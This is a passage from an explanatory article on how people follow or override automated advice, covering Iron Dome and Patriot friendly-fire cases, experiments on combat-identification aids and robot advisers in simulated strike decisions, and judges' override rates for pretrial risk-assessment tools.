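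Crews may also hold fire when they doubt what an aircraft is. In December 2024, another Houthi drone hit a residential building in the Israeli city of Yavne. The air force had not shot it down because it had not tracked the drone continuously and suspected it was a civilian aircraft, according to i24NEWS's *IDF probe says Air Force at fault for Houthi UAV*. In 2018, by contrast, doubt had favoured firing, which makes sense because a suspected rocket is unlikely to be a passenger aircraft.

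The failure of November 21, 2020 is harder to classify. Iron Dome did not engage a rocket from Gaza that hit an empty warehouse in southern Israel. Gross (2020), in *Army probing rogue IDF tank fire on Hamas post after rocket strike*, reported that the rocket had been heading for a populated area that was empty at the time. The air force investigated this and other recent cases in which Iron Dome had not fired. According to Israel National News, the air force found neither human error nor a malfunction in the detection and warning systems. It attributed the failures to various "technical and operational components" and maintained that the crews had acted as required.

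No interceptor was launched, so this was not a missed interception. The published findings exclude human error and one kind of machine error, but they don't establish why the battery did not fire. If the software wrongly forecast that the rocket would land in open ground, or if the map did not mark the warehouse as protected, the crew may have followed a false all-clear. If the battery was unable to launch, the advice made no difference.

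Other failures are easier to classify. Levaton reported in *Air Force says rocket fired from Gaza earlier this evening wasn't intercepted* that the air force blamed human error for the failure to intercept a mortar shell that fell near Nirim. In May 2023 it blamed a technical problem for letting rockets through and claimed a success rate of 90.5% after the repair, according to Ynet's *IDF probe finds, fixes Iron Dome glitch during Gaza barrage*. At the start of the 2026 war with Iran, a ballistic missile killed nine people in Beit Shemesh after several interceptors missed it. Officials told Ynet (2026) that an Arrow, an Israeli interceptor that the air force had not used, would have had a much better chance of stopping it. This was a missed interception, and perhaps a poor choice of firing plan, rather than a false all-clear, because the defenders tried to stop the missile.

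### The Patriot deaths of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews failed to stop mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft. The first victims were the two crew members of a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The plane did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, most likely because of a power failure. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification system, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

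The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than an Iron Dome crew often gets. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew fired. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

The second plane was a U.S. Navy F/A-18, shot down on April 2. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, describes the events from his experience there in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado was shot down, units left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted another check before any launch.

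Radar interference then produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order started an attack. The interceptor searched for the missile, found the F/A-18 and killed its pilot. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the attack after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

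Friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. Patriot engaged only nine real ballistic missiles. The two mistaken attacks were about one for every 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the 11 engagements. The board argued that a largely automatic system with operators who trusted it would suit a heavy missile attack, but was poorly suited to skies with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

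Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since almost everything in the air was American or British. He wanted much more restrictive rules of engagement if the system could not tell planes from missiles. But the computer had labelled both targets as missiles, so a ban on shooting at aircraft would have saved the Tornado only if the crew had doubted the label.

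### What a human veto is worth

American policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons. In Hawley's experience, officials consider the requirement met even if there is little more than a "warm body" at the controls. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. He also considers it unreasonable to expect people to watch a machine for hours while nothing happens and then reliably step in within seconds, because people are poor at this.

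In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts studied 28 air-defence systems and concluded that human control has become meaningless in some targeting decisions, because the machines work too fast and their tasks are too complex for operators to deliberate. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the machine's decisions. They also want operators to be able to abort an attack.

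Bode and Watts write about machines that use force, but an Iron Dome soldier needs the same understanding of the software to judge whether a rocket is safe to leave alone. Training can provide that understanding, but a trained soldier may still not know that a child is on the beach, and five seconds is too little time to question a forecast. The soldier can also follow advice to hold fire without making any decision.

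One of Bode and Watts's own cases shows that more time and more human control don't guarantee a better decision. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on radar, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The captain of a nearby frigate had the same radar data and held fire. The Vincennes's computer had not advised holding fire, so the crew did not strictly override it, but they did act against evidence on their own screens. Bode and Watts put more weight on how the system presented its data. It had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the captain did not know.

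Since 2003 the army has added oversight of Patriot's launch decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley welcomes this but reports that similar mistakes still occur in tests, especially when crews face something they have not trained for. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the U.S. Air Force took a more drastic step, prohibiting Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the rule could have let one through. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign and, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

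## Experiments on advice to spare or to strike a target

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then directed the U.S. Army to address the problem. One result was the combat identification aid, which lets a soldier check a target before shooting. The soldier points a device on the rifle at the target and sends a coded signal. The device indicates "friend" if a working transponder on the target returns a valid coded reply, and "unknown" otherwise.

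A combat identification aid's answer of "friend" amounts to advice to hold fire, so it is a recommendation of inaction. "Unknown" is closer to an abstention, because it leaves the soldier to decide by eye. It isn't advice to shoot, since the aid gives the same answer for an enemy, a civilian and a friend with a flat battery. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, points out that the aid can't positively identify anyone as a threat.

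### Why "unknown" is weak evidence

A "friend" answer is wrong only if an enemy has obtained a transponder or can fake its reply. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, warn of such faking, which armies have to prevent by encrypting the signals and changing the keys often. As long as that works, a soldier who gets a "friend" answer can be almost certain that the target is friendly.

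The meaning of "unknown" depends on who else is around. Let *f* be the share of targets that are friends, and *r* the share of friends whose transponders reply. The chance that an "unknown" target is a friend is then

*f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)]

The share of "unknown" targets that are friends equals the number of friends whose transponders fail to reply, divided by that number plus everyone who is not a friend. If 60% of friends' transponders reply and one target in three is a friend, 17% of the "unknown" targets are friends. If nine in ten targets are friends, the share rises to 78%, and a soldier who shoots at every "unknown" target will mostly be shooting at friends. The conditions were similar when a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado in 2003. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request, and many friendly aircraft were flying.

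An early estimate put the reliability of the rifle-mounted hardware near 99%, and a device that reliable would cut the 78% to about 8%. But Kogler expects reliability to be lower in combat, where some allies have no transponders, batteries run out and equipment gets damaged.

People may also read "unknown" as "enemy" out of habit. PLOS's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) describes research by Scott Danielson and colleagues, who found that people tend to assume an unidentified bystander in a war zone is a combatant. The research did not study identification aids, but a soldier who made the same assumption would treat a missing reply from one as permission to fire.

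### Holding fire on a "friend" answer

In Kogler's experiment, twelve American military police soldiers fired live ammunition at targets that popped up for three to four seconds, 75 to 200 metres away. In every run of 15 targets, five wore standard American camouflage and ten a tiger-stripe pattern that marked them as enemies. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. They fired without an aid, with one that recognised every friend, and with one that recognised three friends out of five and returned "unknown" for the other two. Kogler told them before each run which aid they had.

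Without an aid, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot at an average of 3.4 of the five friends. With the perfect aid, nobody shot at a friend in any of the 180 cases. The 60% aid clearly helped in the darkest goggles but made no significant difference in the two lighter pairs. The soldiers reported relying mainly on their eyes in the clearest goggles and mainly on the aid in the darkest, where a wrong "unknown" from the aid could do the most harm.

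Restraint did not worsen their combat performance. They missed about one enemy in ten with or without an aid. They took no longer to fire at enemies, averaging 3.3 seconds with an aid and 3.4 without, even though checking a target took 1.9 seconds. Kogler suggests that the aid's answer made the rest of the decision faster.

Zero shots in 180 is an impressive result, even if twelve people are a small sample. But both aids could make mistakes only by answering "unknown", so "friend" was always right, and soldiers who held fire on that advice never let an enemy through. The result shows that trained people will follow a recommendation of inaction that they know to be infallible. It is harder to follow an air-defence computer's advice to hold fire when doing so leaves a 4% chance of a hit.

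Bryant and Smith tested a similar aid on 24 volunteers in a modified computer game. The player guarded a checkpoint and had to shoot enemies, who differed from friends in their uniform, weapon, walk and whether they were aiming a rifle. A light on the player's rifle lit up blue to signal a friend and stayed off if no friend had replied. With the light, players shot fewer friends and more enemies than without it. A handheld map of friendly soldiers' positions worked about as well overall, although players with the map were more inclined to shoot.

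In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the map by ten seconds. Players then shot significantly more friends, even when they were warned about the delay. The warning probably didn't help because players who knew the map was ten seconds old still didn't know where everyone was at that moment.

### Knowing how often the aid is wrong

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet et al. (2001) showed 91 students 226 slides of military terrain, some with a camouflaged soldier, and asked whether a soldier was there. The students had help from an automatic detector that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

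Kogler reports that the students over-relied on the detector more than they under-relied on it, even when it performed worst, and that they were not especially sensitive to its reliability. This finding combines responses to all-clears and alarms, so it can't show whether people trust an all-clear more than an alarm.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. Their work was part of a Canadian military project that Bryant (2009) summarised in *Combat Identification (15au)*. To judge whether people relied on the aid too much or too little, the researchers compared each participant's readiness to fire with that of an ideal decision-maker.

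How much visual evidence a soldier should require before shooting at an "unknown" target depends on how often the aid misses a friend. Suppose half of all targets are friends, and shooting a friend is exactly as bad as sparing an enemy. If the aid misses 20% of friends, then out of 100 targets it labels 10 friends and 50 enemies "unknown", so the odds that an "unknown" target is a friend are 1 to 5. If it misses 50% of friends, the odds are 25 to 50, or 1 to 2. A soldier with the worse aid should therefore require two and a half times as much visual evidence before shooting.

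Participants had trouble estimating the aid's reliability when they weren't told it. The more reliable they thought the aid was, the more they trusted it and, in turn, relied on it, so a wrong estimate could lead them to overuse a bad aid or underuse a good one. Bryant reports that both trust and reliance became appropriate when the researchers told participants the true reliability. Participants could use this information to decide how much evidence to require before firing, which they could not do with a warning about an old map.

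### A robot that disagreed at random

The early aids gave one-word answers. More recent experiments use advisers that talk. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to fly a simulated drone to 12 destinations with a robot as their partner. Each trial ran as follows:

1. Eight aerial photographs of buildings flashed past, each for 0.65 seconds. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde, which meant civilians.
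2. One photograph came back without its symbol. The participant decided whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot gave its own opinion.
4. The participant identified the target again and gave a new confidence rating.
5. The robot repeated its agreement or disagreement, and the participant fired a missile or withdrew.

The robot could not process the photographs. It agreed with the participant in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of which answer was correct. It had introduced itself as fallible and had explained that the decision was the participant's. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was right.

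The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. To keep participants from never firing, they also told them at the start that civilians would also die if they failed to kill enemies.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 American adults online |
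| Changed the identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the identification after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding on force, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people's final answers were less accurate than chance when the robot contradicted them. The accuracy drops of 18 and 24 percentage points apply only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, almost everyone kept their first answer, so the loss over all 12 trials was roughly half as large.

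The robot's appearance and voice made little difference to how often people changed their answers. In the first experiment, some students sat across from a life-sized humanoid and others saw it projected on a screen, and the two groups changed their answers about equally often. The second experiment compared the projected humanoid with two versions of a plain machine with cameras, one that talked as the humanoid did and one that gave its opinion in a text box. When the robot disagreed with them, people changed their identifications in 67.9% of cases with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text box.

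Participants' initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The robot's agreement raised confidence by about 16 points in both experiments, although its answers were random and carried no information. An Iron Dome soldier who has no evidence apart from the computer's forecast is in the same position as the less confident participants.

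Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and argue that people might have been expected to notice that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty. That would have been difficult in 12 trials. If a participant is right 72% of the time and a good robot is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 32% of trials. The good robot would then disagree at least six times in about one in six sets of 12 trials, so six disagreements are only weak evidence that a robot is useless.

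Changing their minds was often reasonable given what participants believed. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who is 50% sure of an answer should defer to a partner who is right more than half the time. Participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was such a partner. The researchers had encouraged this assumption by presenting the robot as programmed to process such images, so the results apply more to untested machines with plausible introductions than to machines that people have seen fail.

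### Advice to spare was more persuasive

When the robot disagreed with people who had seen enemies, it was advising them to spare the target, and when it disagreed with people who had seen civilians, it was advising them to strike. In both experiments, people who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds, so advice to spare overturned more decisions than advice to strike did.

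Holbrook and colleagues report this difference as coefficients in a statistical model. If these are log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of changing an identification were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "civilian" in both experiments. For the decision to fire or withdraw, the ratio was 2.1 in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second.

As a rough estimate, if participants in the first experiment had given the two answers equally often, a ratio of 1.6 would split the overall 58.3% into about 64% for those who had first seen enemies and 52% for those who had first seen civilians. People would then have overridden about 36% of the robot's contrary advice to spare and 48% of its contrary advice to strike. Both rates exclude trials in which the robot agreed, when hardly anyone overrode it.

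The researchers attribute the difference to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. They suggest that people might also resist bad advice to harm more than bad advice to refrain in real decisions. This is plausible, but the experiment did not assign the direction of the advice at random. Only people who had already answered "enemy" could receive contrary advice to spare. If some of them tended to guess "enemy" when they were unsure, they would have given up that answer easily without being reluctant to kill anyone. The statistical model accounts for whether the first answer was correct, but not for how confident the participant was in it.

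Two other findings favour the researchers' explanation. First, the ratio was larger for firing than for identification. Uncertain memory should affect both decisions, whereas reluctance to kill should matter most in the decision to fire. The second finding comes from *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), which used a similar shooting game to test how players handled unreliable signs of who was friend or enemy. Players became much more cautious about shooting when friends sometimes lacked one of their usual features, but only slightly readier to shoot when enemies sometimes lacked one of theirs. The game had no adviser, so the caution came from the players themselves.

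If people do lean towards sparing, they would follow advice to spare more readily than equally reliable advice to strike, and so would accept a false all-clear more readily than a false alarm. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the robot's advice was equally worthless whether it was to spare or to strike, so any extra willingness to follow advice to spare left more enemies alive as well as saving more civilians.

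### Cadets and a familiar adviser

People in these experiments had only just met their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with theirs for three months. During a course on military strategy, 41 cadets had a robot with a humanlike head as their mission assistant and 21 had a human. The assistants did the same jobs, such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

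At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war with five possible outcomes. These ranged from the deaths of all the soldiers and no civilians (about 6 million people) to the deaths of all the civilians and no soldiers (about 4 million). The three options in between divided the deaths between the two groups. Cadets first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, it recommended that they minimise civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

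After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their choice, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the second. Everyone who changed their choice after the second recommendation, including some cadets who had not changed it after the first, moved towards fewer civilian deaths. About two-thirds of all cadets ended with their original choice, and most of the rest ended with one more protective of civilians.

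The robot was about as persuasive as the human. After the first recommendation, 49% of cadets advised by the robot changed their choice, compared with 48% of those advised by the human. But the groups were small, so the true rates could differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. Cadets' written comments about the robot were less favorable, with one explaining, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Very few cadets in either group wrote that they were simply following their adviser.

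Tossell and colleagues call the return to the original choice a "moral rebound". The design allows several other explanations, because every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. Most cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians from the start, so the first recommendation opposed their initial view and the second supported it. Those who switched back may have found the second recommendation persuasive, regretted their first change, or followed whatever the assistant recommended last. Reversing the order for half of the cadets would have helped to separate these possibilities, as would adding a group that answered three times without advice.

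All five options in the imaginary war sacrificed somebody, and none let cadets leave events alone. The experiment therefore shows that an adviser can change whose lives people choose to protect, but it can't show whether people prefer advice to act or advice to refrain, although cadets did return to the option that spared civilians.

### When sparing a target has a price

The instructions in these experiments strongly affected whether participants spared or struck a target. In pilot tests for their checkpoint games, Bryant and Smith found that volunteers were too cautious because they worried about shooting friends. They then told later players that the enemies were planning to attack an orphanage. With a different story, players might have overridden the same aid more or less often.

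Fictional harm also affects people's decisions less than real harm. When participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments fired, they saw an animation of the site exploding, but when they wrongly spared an enemy, they saw no victims and never learned of the mistake. Volunteers in the online experiment received $4.50, and their mistakes harmed nobody. These conditions make restraint easy and may explain part of the advantage of advice to spare.

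In air defence, unlike in the students' task, holding fire is usually the deadlier mistake. A reluctance to kill would not restrain the crew, because a rocket has no one on board. The students' preference for sparing people is therefore poor evidence that a crew would accept advice to let a rocket fall.

An experiment could test this with small sums of money. Suppose each participant defends a town, pays 50 cents for every interceptor and loses $5 whenever a rocket hits. If interceptors always work, firing saves money only when the chance of a hit is above 10%. Holding fire on 100 rockets with a 4% chance each would cost $20 on average, and firing at all of them would cost $50. The computer should therefore advise holding fire, and participants who followed that advice would sometimes see a rocket hit the town.

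To compare this with advice to fire, an experiment would need rockets as far above the threshold as these are below it. At a 16% chance of a hit, holding fire costs 80 cents on average and firing costs 50, so overriding advice to fire wastes 30 cents. At 4%, holding fire costs 20 cents on average, so overriding advice to hold fire also wastes 30 cents. Because the stakes are equal, a difference in override rates would reveal a preference for acting or for holding back. Comparing the rates before and after a participant's first $5 loss would show how much a single false all-clear affects overriding.

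## How often judges override advice to release

Overrides are easier to measure in American courts than in air defence, because researchers can obtain records of both the computer's advice and the judge's decision. In one city, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant before trial, while in New York they overrode 70% in violent felony cases. This gap comes partly from how judges behave and partly from what researchers count as release.

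### From an arrest to a recommendation

A pretrial risk assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest if the judge allows release before trial. Angelova and colleagues studied one such tool in a large mid-Atlantic city. It works like this:

1. The software takes in facts such as the defendant's age, age at first arrest, past convictions, pending charges, and probation or parole status.
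2. It converts these facts into points. The total runs from 0 to 30 for the risk of a new arrest and from 0 to 73 for the risk of missing court.
3. It condenses each total into a score from 1 to 6, which the judge sees.
4. If the score for a new arrest is 6, it recommends detention, whatever the other score. Otherwise it recommends release.

About 84% of defendants were recommended for release, 25% without conditions and the rest with regular check-ins by phone or in person. Check-ins are a mild intervention, but the defendant stays out of jail.

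New York City's tool predicts only whether people will return to court. Researchers chose its inputs by analysing more than 1.6 million arrests, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, which runs the tool. The tool scores each defendant from 0 to 25, with high scores for those most likely to return. It then recommends release on recognizance (without bail or supervision), recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options, which is close to an abstention.

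Both tools recommend release for some defendants who would go on to miss court or be arrested again. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) report in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that, in the latest validation of New York's tool, 90% of people who went free after it recommended unconditional release attended every court date. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 14% of defendants with a release recommendation would miss court or be arrested again if judges released them all.

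### Override rates in the mid-Atlantic city

The researchers examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations. Their instructions were to release most defendants, and they released 83%. A judge who released everyone would override every recommendation to detain and no recommendation to release.

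The software still influenced judges. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cut-off where its advice changes from release to detention, although defendants just on either side of the cut-off pose similar risks.

These override rates count departures from the software's automatic recommendation. Pretrial officers proposed a different decision in about 8% of cases, nearly always detention. Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight jurisdictions and reports that officers can override risk assessments much as judges can. A judge who jails someone against the software's advice may therefore be following an officer's recommendation.

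The rates also depend on whether defendants got out of jail, so those who paid bail count as released and those who did not count as detained. If a judge sets the same bail for two defendants with release recommendations and only one can afford it, the data show one recommendation followed and one overridden. The software never recommends money bail, but 37% of released defendants had it as a condition. Judges therefore departed from the advice more than 12% of the time.

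### What detained defendants would have done

Since nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, Angelova and colleagues estimate it from differences between judges:

1. Within a given shift, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so different judges see similar defendants.
2. The researchers take all defendants below a certain risk score. For each judge, they plot the share released against the rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) among those released.
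3. They draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that score went free, as the algorithm would recommend.
4. They repeat this for other cut-offs and compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

In an invented example, the algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. One judge releases 85% of this group, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 95% of the group, and 13% of those released commit misconduct. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 13.5% for the algorithm. A third judge also releases 80% of all defendants but has a misconduct rate of 16%, which is 2.5 percentage points worse than the algorithm's.

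In the real data, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same share. About 69% of judges did worse than a lottery would have.

The 90% figure is fairly robust. It stayed between 87% and 95% when the researchers used a more cautious extrapolation, weighted offences by their cost to society, or used a more sophisticated algorithm. The lottery comparison is less certain. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges did release. These numbers imply a rate of only about 9% among detained defendants, so judges would have been detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. At the top of that range, the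 rate among detained defendants would be about 21%, and judges would on average have done better than chance.

### Unconditional release in New York

Goh and colleagues analysed 251,917 New York cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended unconditional release for 79% of people facing violent felony charges, and judges followed this advice in 30% of cases. For nonviolent felony charges, it recommended release for 77% of people and judges followed the advice in 51% of cases. For misdemeanour charges, the figures were 92% and 83%.

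When the tool recommended against unconditional release, judges followed it in 96% of violent felony cases and 89% of nonviolent ones. In felony cases, New York's judges followed advice to intervene far more often than advice not to, the reverse of the pattern in the mid-Atlantic city. Advice to intervene was easier to follow in New York because imposing any condition counted as following it, including supervision outside jail.

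New York law does not allow judges to set bail because a defendant may endanger the public, which would otherwise be an obvious reason to override release recommendations in violent cases. Judges may restrict defendants only as far as necessary to ensure that they return to court. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release and who went free, 92% attended every court date. Yet judges followed only 11% of release recommendations in violent felony cases involving firearms or other weapons. The law is not entirely clear, however, because it also requires judges to consider matters that may not predict attendance, such as a history of using firearms and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm.

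Goh and colleagues can't tell how often judges consulted the assessment, so the New York figures measure judges' disagreement with the tool, not its influence on them.

### Differences between judges

Judges differ widely in how often they follow advice to release. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, found that 15% of judges followed this advice less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped predict the rate, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

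The judges who most often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Reoffending was no higher among the defendants assigned to the judges who followed it most. This comparison includes detained defendants, so it avoids the problem of measuring outcomes only for those released. If both groups of judges saw similar defendants, it is good evidence that the stricter judges' extra detentions did little for public safety.

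In Kentucky, a June 2011 policy made release without secured money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Roadblock to Reform* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants from 63% to 100%. The rate rose to 67%, then fell below 63% within a couple of years. The median judge granted release without money bail to only 37% of these defendants, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. Individual judges ranged from almost never granting it to granting it to more than 70%.

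The Kentucky recommendation did change decisions, though. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases on either side of the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the policy began. In borderline cases, the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to waive money bail, perhaps because they expect less blame for mistakes when they follow official advice. If judges would otherwise have waived money bail for 30 of 100 such defendants, they would now waive it for about 40. Many of the extra ten would presumably have paid bail and gone free anyway, which may be why the release rate barely changed.

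Virginia's tool is used at sentencing, when the court must impose some sentence on a convicted offender. It identifies low-risk nonviolent offenders and recommends diverting them from prison or jail, usually to probation or another community sanction. The median judge diverted about 40% of them, while the strictest judges diverted around 20% and the most lenient almost 70%. Judges paid some attention to the tool. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that offenders who only just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who only just missed it.

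| Place | Advice | What counts as following it | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | Release, with or without check-ins | Any release before trial, including on paid bail | 12% |
| New York, misdemeanours (Goh and colleagues) | Unconditional release | Unconditional release | 17% |
| New York, nonviolent felonies | Unconditional release | Unconditional release | 49% |
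| New York, violent felonies | Unconditional release | Unconditional release | 70% |
| Kentucky, median judge (Stevenson and Doleac) | Release without money bail | Release without money bail | 63% |
| Virginia, median judge (Stevenson and Doleac) | Diversion from prison or jail | Probation, community sanctions or, for some, a shorter jail term | about 60% |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference comes from the options open to the judge. Among people facing violent felony charges in New York who had a release recommendation, judges ordered supervised release for 29% and set bail or ordered detention for 41%. Counting supervised release as release would lower the override rate from 70% to 41%. The mid-Atlantic definition would lower it further, because some defendants pay their bail. Kentucky's figures show a similar gap, with a release rate of 67% even though the median judge waived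 money bail for only 37%.

The override rate also depends on the tool's cut-off for recommending release, since judges follow its advice more often in easy cases. In New York's nonviolent felony cases, judges followed 71% of release recommendations for people with a perfect score of 25, but only 37% for those with 19 or 20. If the tool had recommended release only for perfect scores, the override rate would have been 29% instead of 49%. For violent felonies, the same change would have reduced it only from 70% to 61%. People with a perfect score attend every court date 96% of the time, yet most of those charged with a violent felony did not get unconditional release, so the charge itself evidently weighed heavily with judges.

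Local practice also affects how often judges override advice to release. In nonviolent felony cases, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed 39% to 43%. Bronx judges also released people unconditionally against the tool's advice more often than judges elsewhere, in about a third of nonviolent felony cases and half of misdemeanours, so greater trust in the tool does not fully explain the gap. Goh and colleagues suggest that the policies of each borough's prosecutors may contribute to differences between boroughs.

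How judges get and keep their jobs may also matter. In New Jersey, jail populations fell sharply after the state adopted a risk assessment as part of a wider bail reform. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governors appoint its judges and supported the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges face elections and can lose votes over a release that goes wrong. New Jersey changed several things at once, so we can't isolate the effect of appointing judges.

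### When a judge knows more than the tool

About 10% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the algorithm, so some overrides are useful. Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar criminal records, so a court couldn't identify its best judges by how rarely they override it. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict skill either, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

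The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacks, such as reports of mental illness, a threat to a witness or the details of the alleged offence. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the stronger judges, who more often used conditions such as drug treatment.

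Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Stronger judges' rates hardly changed after such cases.

Banning overrides would have reduced misconduct on average in this city, but it would also have stopped the stronger judges from improving on the advice. Letting only those judges override would avoid that loss, but the estimates are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

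Judges can also override a tool deliberately, even when doing so raises the risk of a new crime. Virginia's judges often spared young offenders with high scores because courts traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac calculated that full compliance with the tool would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but the actual increase was 4 points. They expect the same reluctance to influence bail decisions. If so, some apparent prediction errors are deliberate choices. Angelova and colleagues reply that bail judges in the city they studied are allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that most still did worse than the algorithm within separate age groups.

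Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give judges more benefit of the doubt. They classify a judge as making systematic mistakes only if the judge's decisions could not be explained by private information or by preferences based on characteristics such as the defendant's race and age. At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes by this test, mainly by distinguishing too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants. The other judges may have made mistakes too, since the test cannot rule out hidden reasons for their decisions. The study covers release decisions in general, so the 20% is not directly comparable with the 90% in the mid-Atlantic city.

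### Objections to the tools

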